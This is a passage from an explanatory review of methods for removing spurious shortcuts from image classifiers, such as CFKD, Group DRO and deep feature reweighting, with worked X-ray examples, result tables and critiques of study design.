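An oracle can teach the student more than which feature to ignore. CFKD raised accuracy even when the training data had no planted correlation. Bender and colleagues infer that it removed other, unknown shortcuts, but it could equally have passed on ordinary task knowledge that the oracle learned from its larger training set.

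### When one class has too few examples

A spurious correlation can also arise by chance. Suppose an irrelevant mark appears on half of all X-rays, sick or healthy, and the data include only $n$ sick patients. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, point out that the mark is either present on all of the sick patients' X-rays or absent from all of them with probability

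$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}.$$

With five sick patients, the chance is 1 in 16, so a network that can detect 160 such marks would find about ten that fit every sick patient. Adding healthy patients helps, because half of them will have the mark too. It helps much less with something like a copyright tag, which is rare among healthy patients.

The usual remedy for class imbalance gives the small class more weight, but this also gives more weight to its accidental patterns. Hackstein and Bender instead applied CFKD, again with oracle teachers, and compared it with networks trained on balanced batches. With 100 examples of the small class and 1,000 of the large one, CFKD raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.90 for recognising smiles, from 0.80 to 0.88 for telling men from women, and from 0.88 to 0.92 for detecting cancer in tissue. With 200 examples of the small class and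 6,000 of the large one, the gains were at most 0.014, with no gain for cancer.

CFKD helped most where data were scarcest, which fits the paper's argument. But with 100 examples, the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, so perfect accidental matches of this kind can't explain the results. The networks may have relied on weaker patterns or on correlations already present in the photographs. The main results also don't include group accuracies, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing shortcuts and how much from the oracle's better knowledge of the small class.

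### What the edits get wrong

Delzer and Bender trained their generator on the same biased images as the student. A generator trained this way on the X-rays would have almost no examples of lesions without tags, so it might fade the lesion whenever it removed the tag. The teacher would then reject many edits, and the rare group would stay small. Even a perfect edit only removes the tag from an image of a specialist hospital patient. The real untagged patients come from the screening hospital and may have earlier, milder disease, which removing tags cannot reproduce.

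The teacher's mistakes matter more than their number suggests because CFKD adds labels mostly to rare groups, which have little real data to outweigh them. This is a reason to doubt the argument by Bender and colleagues in 2023 that CFKD is about as robust to wrong labels as ordinary training. Suppose 245 of the edits remove both the tag and the lesion, and the teacher wrongly labels 10% of the resulting X-rays "sick". The training data would then gain about 25 healthy, untagged X-rays labelled "sick", compared with ten real untagged X-rays of sick patients. A teacher who had also learned to trust the tag would accept every edit as a true counterfactual and so would not correct the classifier.

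Generated images may also carry faint traces of the generator. Nauta and colleagues raised this worry about their painted-out regions but found little sign of it. The problem could in principle be worse for CFKD. In the enlarged X-ray data, a tag goes with "sick" on real images and with "healthy" on generated ones, so a network that could tell real images from generated ones could fit nearly all of the data and still rely on the tag for real patients. The gains on real test images show that this didn't happen to any great extent. Keeping the true counterfactuals, as the 2023 version did, should make it less likely, because some generated images would then have the same link between tag and diagnosis as the real ones.

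Judging the edits also takes a lot of work. Delzer and Bender made four edits per image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, reduce this work by changing an image's representation along one direction at a time and having a diffusion model draw the result. The teacher judges each direction as a whole from a set of before-and-after pairs. On the squares, this removed 80% of the average group error, as much as judging every edit. On hair colour, it removed 21%, compared with 33% when every edit was judged, because the teacher had to accept or reject good and bad edits together. The new generator is also much faster, making about 48 edits per second on the squares, compared with 0.02 for SCE.

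Its edits are less precise on varied photographs. In a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, the method found a shortcut nobody had reported, a view down the rails. But the edits often redrew the whole scene, sometimes leaving an empty track, which has no correct label. Retraining on the edits raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The groups with tracks contained only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars, so classifying one more image correctly in either group would have raised the average by at least that much.

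## Do repairs guided by explanations beat repairs that use none?

A developer who has recorded which X-rays carry the tag can repair the classifier without heatmaps, counterfactuals, concept directions or any other explanation. Each image then has a group label, which gives its class and whether it contains the shortcut feature. The developer can use these labels to measure accuracy for each group and train the network until it does well on the worst one. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting both work this way and need group labels, and researchers often compare new repairs with them.

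### Group DRO

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimised the loss of the worst-off group instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\text{ in group }g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. On the 1,000 X-rays from the two hospitals, the tag-only model is wrong 2% of the time and the lung model 5% of the time, so the tag-only model does better on average. But the tag-only model is wrong 100% of the time in its worst group, compared with 5% for the lung model, so the lung model does better under Group DRO.

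Training only on the group that is currently worst can be unstable. The algorithm therefore gives each group a weight $q_g$, multiplies it by $\exp(\eta\,\ell_g)$ whenever it measures that group's loss $\ell_g$, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. Groups with high losses gradually gain influence, while the others still contribute to training.

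With standard settings, Group DRO achieved little. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, Group DRO and ordinary training both classified almost every training image correctly in every group, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group in the test. A network that has memorised its training images has almost no loss in any group, which leaves Group DRO nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues got it to work by preventing memorisation, with either much stronger weight decay or early stopping. Compared with a tuned ordinary network, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 88.9% on hair colour, from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds (images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds), and from 66.4% to 77.7% on pairs of sentences. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

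Sampling every group equally often is a simpler remedy. It came fairly close to Group DRO on the two image datasets, but on the sentence-pair dataset its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, lower than with ordinary training.

### Deep feature reweighting

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs them only for a smaller set, and it retrains only the network's last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, based DFR on the finding that a biased network has often learned the intended feature too. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images with mixed backgrounds, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on grey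 backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the biased network could recognise the birds nearly as well but gave the background too much weight.

DFR discards the network's last layer and fits a new one on a balanced set, with equally many images from each group. In the two-feature X-ray classifier, the old last layer computes 3 × tag + 1 × lesion. Half of the tagged patients in the balanced set are healthy, so the tag doesn't predict the diagnosis, and giving it weight would not improve the new layer's fit.

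The method can't recover a feature that the network never learned or has since lost. Kirichenko and colleagues joined handwritten digits to pictures of cars and trucks. When the digit always predicted the label, the new layer could not identify the vehicles accurately. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that useful information can also be lost before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier on features selected from all layers, which raised worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

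### Nine settings with very few examples

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared these two methods with three that use explanations: P-ClArC, which projects out a concept direction; RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity along that direction; and CFKD, which retrains on counterfactuals that a teacher has labelled. They tested the methods in nine settings drawn from five tasks. For each of four tasks, they built two datasets of 1,000 images, one with two rare groups and the other with a single rare group. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. For the fifth task, they used the follicle collection unaltered. It was larger and less imbalanced, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

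In each setting, every method started from the same biased network. The four methods that need group labels received the true labels. The table gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. The last row is the plain mean over all nine settings, including two not shown.

| Task (number of rare groups) | Original | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
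| Squares (two) | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares (one) | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling (one) | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond hair (two) | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
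| Cancer in tissue (two) | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Cancer in tissue (one) | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of all nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

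CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine settings, RR-ClArC in two and DFR in one. On worst-group accuracy, CFKD came first in four settings, RR-ClArC in three, and Group DRO and DFR in one each. CFKD's mean lead over Group DRO was 15 points on worst-group accuracy and 13 on average accuracy. Group DRO and P-ClArC had about the same worst-group accuracy when averaged over all nine settings, and they were the only methods that raised average accuracy in every setting.

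The tissue samples with one rare group are the main exception to the overall result. DFR had the best average there and Group DRO the best worst-group accuracy, while CFKD left the average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender inspected CFKD's edited images and found them plausible, but could not tell what had gone wrong, partly because judging such images takes a pathologist's knowledge.

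The methods also differ in how much computation they need. DFR usually finished within a few passes through its data, and P-ClArC took a minute or two. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes but never took more than two hours. CFKD needed the most computation because it had to generate counterfactuals.

### How much of the lead comes from the design?

Bender helped invent CFKD, and both authors co-wrote the 2025 paper that developed it further. They published their code, so others can check the results, but their choices in running the rival methods deserve a close look.

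CFKD's clearest advantage is its teacher, an oracle trained on unbiased data. The other methods had the true group labels, which CFKD doesn't need, but no model trained on unbiased images. Comparing RR-ClArC with Group DRO avoids this problem, because both used the same images and labels and neither had a teacher. RR-ClArC had the higher average in eight of the nine settings and the higher worst-group accuracy in seven, with one tie. This is better evidence for explanations than CFKD's first place, though still imperfect, because Delzer and Bender searched many more hyperparameter settings for RR-ClArC than for Group DRO, where they tuned only the weight decay.

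Delzer and Bender also tested DFR and Group DRO under conditions that the methods' inventors had advised against or avoided. Kirichenko and colleagues found that DFR works much better on images the network has not trained on. Delzer and Bender had no such images available, so outside the follicle data DFR had to reuse 32 training images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On the follicles, DFR had 372 images, of which the network had classified only 81.6% correctly beforehand, and it came second on average accuracy and first on worst-group accuracy. Researchers normally use Group DRO from the start of training, but here it began with a network that had often memorised the rare groups.

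Delzer and Bender suggest that DFR may also have failed on the squares because a simple feature such as brightness may be easier to separate in earlier layers than in the last one. Their results make this explanation unlikely, because CFKD also retrained only the last layer in this study and reached 94.5% on the squares, compared with 52.1% for DFR. The last layer must therefore have contained the necessary information. DFR lacked examples, which CFKD's counterfactuals supplied. Much of CFKD's lead may therefore come from having more images in the rare groups, though it needed an explanation method to make those images.

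A poor repair can also look perfect by chance. With two rare groups, a repaired network that gets only half of each group right would still classify all four rare validation images correctly one time in 16, so a search over 100 such networks would find about six that look perfect. This risk is greatest for the methods with the most settings to tune. On the blond hair task with one rare group, Delzer and Bender chose the wrong layer for P-ClArC based on validation accuracy and ended up with a worse network than the best one they had trained.

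### When the labels come from SpRAy

A developer who has only just discovered the tag won't have true group labels. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. In four of the nine settings, its labels were too poor to use at all, and only CFKD could still run. The table gives average group accuracy in the other five, first with the true labels and then with SpRAy's:

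| Task (number of rare groups) | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (two) | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares (one) | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling (two) | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Cancer in tissue (one) | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
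| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Accuracy mostly fell, as expected. RR-ClArC lost about 11 points on both smiles and follicles, which left it below the original network's 72.5% on follicles. On smiles, the wrong labels lowered accuracy mainly by causing a poor choice between candidates. One of the 20 candidates with the highest validation scores would have done about as well as the best network trained with true labels, but a worse one scored higher on the mislabelled validation images.

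In the first row, SpRAy's labels for those squares were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC scored 7 points higher with SpRAy's labels. This suggests that luck can produce a gap of that size, so a similar gap between two methods in a single setting is weak evidence that one is better.

When Group DRO and DFR use group labels from SpRAy, they also depend on explanations, because SpRAy derives the groups from heatmaps. A developer using these labels must then choose whether to use explanations only to find the groups or also to make the repair.

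### With more data

Group DRO and DFR do much better when the rare groups are larger. On the full hair-colour collection, which has 1,387 blond men in its training set, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.3%. On Delzer and Bender's two 1,000-image versions, it reached 35.8% and 41.8%, and the best result for any method was CFKD's 67.9%. The network used on the full collection was also larger and pretrained on ImageNet, so the extra data can't explain the whole difference. Even so, a developer who can collect and label a few hundred more images from the rare groups should probably do so before trying to generate them.

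Delzer and Bender knew of no standard benchmark suite that included CFKD or RR-ClArC, so it is unclear whether explanation-based repairs would keep their lead with plenty of data. There is not much left to gain on images. *ProME* (2026), which uses group labels for validation data, reports worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on hair colour, compared with the 92.9% and 88.3% that DFR reached four years earlier.

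### Without group labels or explanations

Other recent methods try to avoid using group labels or having people inspect heatmaps. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced NSF, which finds rare examples by their position in the network's last layer. Suppose this layer represents each X-ray by two numbers. The first is 3 if the X-ray has a tag and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if it shows a lesion and 0 if not. Suppose also that all sick patients and no healthy ones have lesions, and that the tag is on 98% of sick patients' X-rays and 2% of healthy patients'. The average sick patient is then at (2.94, 1) and the average healthy one at (0.06, 0). A sick patient without a tag is at (0, 1), much closer to the healthy average, so NSF places this patient in the rare group.

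For each class, NSF then averages the common and rare groups with equal weight. This gives means of (1.5, 1) for sick patients and (1.5, 0) for healthy ones, so the two means differ only in the lesion. NSF rescales the features to bring every example close to its class's new mean, and retrains the last layer.

This works only if the shortcut dominates. If the first number were 0.5 × tag, the untagged patient would be closer to the sick average, and NSF would not detect the problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker biases may limit the method. A strong feature also isn't necessarily spurious, and no person in this procedure checks whether it is.

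*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) instead looks for features shared by images that belong to different classes but that the network puts in the same class. It then retrains the last layer so that these features alone no longer lead to that prediction. The table compares the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, that each method's inventors reported. The figures for ordinary training come from Li and colleagues.

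| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| NSF | None | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
| ShortcutProbe | None | 90.8 | 83.4 | 74.3 | 79.9 |

Li and colleagues report that NSF slightly outperforms Group DRO on average, but that advantage comes entirely from the toxic comments dataset. On the other three datasets, NSF and ShortcutProbe both score below Group DRO and DFR. The toxic comments scores also don't seem comparable between papers. Zheng and colleagues got 76.6% from a weakened version of DFR that used only class labels, while Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% for DFR with group labels.

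On chest X-rays, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for Group DRO. That is a good result for a method that uses no group information.

Many methods described as label-free still need group labels, because researchers use the labels to choose the settings. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) criticises this practice, which can make a large difference to results. Just Train Twice, which trains a network and then gives the examples it got wrong more weight in a second round, has a published worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on hair colour, with settings chosen using group labels. When Zheng and colleagues ran it without group labels, it scored 40.6%, less than the 45.6% they got from ordinary training.

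Heatmaps are a poor check on these repairs too. Li and colleagues report that, on the face photographs, the biased network's heatmaps highlighted the hair and the repaired network's highlighted the face, which they count as an improvement. But the task was to recognise hair colour, so the repaired network seems to be using the wrong part of the image, even though its worst-group accuracy rose by 37 points. The heatmaps may come from a reversed version of the task, which Li and colleagues also tried. If they don't, they conflict with the accuracy results.

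### What removal costs

Removing a shortcut usually lowers accuracy on data where the shortcut still predicts the class. On the squares with two rare groups, Group DRO classified about half of the rare images correctly but became less accurate on the common ones. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC avoided that loss. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with altered textures, to make it rely more on shape. When shape and texture conflicted, the network classified by shape 34% of the time, up from 21%, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Mixing ordinary images into the retraining data kept accuracy at 74.5% and still raised the reliance on shape to 31%.

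In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) proved that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when every class occurs equally often with every value of that feature. When a model has more features than training examples, many solutions fit the data, and removing a feature can change which one training selects.

For example, suppose three signs in the lungs each add 2 points to the severity of a disease, but the training patients have only the first sign, and the number printed on their films is always 1. A linear model trained to keep its weights small will give the sign and the number a weight of 1 each, which adds up to the correct score of 2. New patients with only the second sign happen to have the number 2 on their films, so the model scores them correctly. Those with only the third sign have −2, so the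 model scores them −2 instead of 2. If the developer removes the number, the model puts all its weight on the first sign and scores both new groups 0. The error grows from 0 to 2 points for patients with the second sign and shrinks from 4 to 2 for those with the third.

Khani and Liang found similar effects in networks that classified faces and toxic comments. They also found that a form of self-training, in which a model learns from predictions on unlabelled examples, could remove the spurious feature without lowering overall accuracy.

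They also warned that removing one spurious feature can make a model more susceptible to others. In *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li and colleagues named this problem after the fairground game. Suppose an X-ray classifier weighs three pieces of evidence: the lungs with a weight of 1, the tag with a weight of 4, and a left-right marker in one hospital's style with a weight of 2. Each weight is added if the evidence points to the correct diagnosis and subtracted if it doesn't, and the prediction is right when the total is above 0. The lungs always point to the correct diagnosis.

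| Which shortcut misleads | Total before | Total without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 3 |
| Tag only | −1 | 3 |
| Marker only | 3 | −1 |
| Both | −5 | −1 |

Removing the tag corrects the predictions for the second group but causes errors in the third, where the tag had been outweighing the marker. The marker's weight hasn't changed, but retraining could increase it and make matters worse.

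In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analysed this kind of failure in a simplified linear model, for repairs that train on edited images with unchanged labels. In this model, removing more of the shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy for individual groups, as in the table. Deep networks showed the same pattern on synthetic and real images. A developer who tracks only the worst group could therefore miss harm to another. Delzer and Bender planted or studied one shortcut per dataset, so their study can't show which repairs cause this.

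Alavi also examined the effect of mistakes in checking the edits, which CFKD's teacher might make. The repair still works up to a certain rate of wrongly accepted edits, and that rate rises as the edits cover more of the shortcuts. But if the training data contain no noise, a single wrongly accepted edit can make the model ignore the intended feature altogether.
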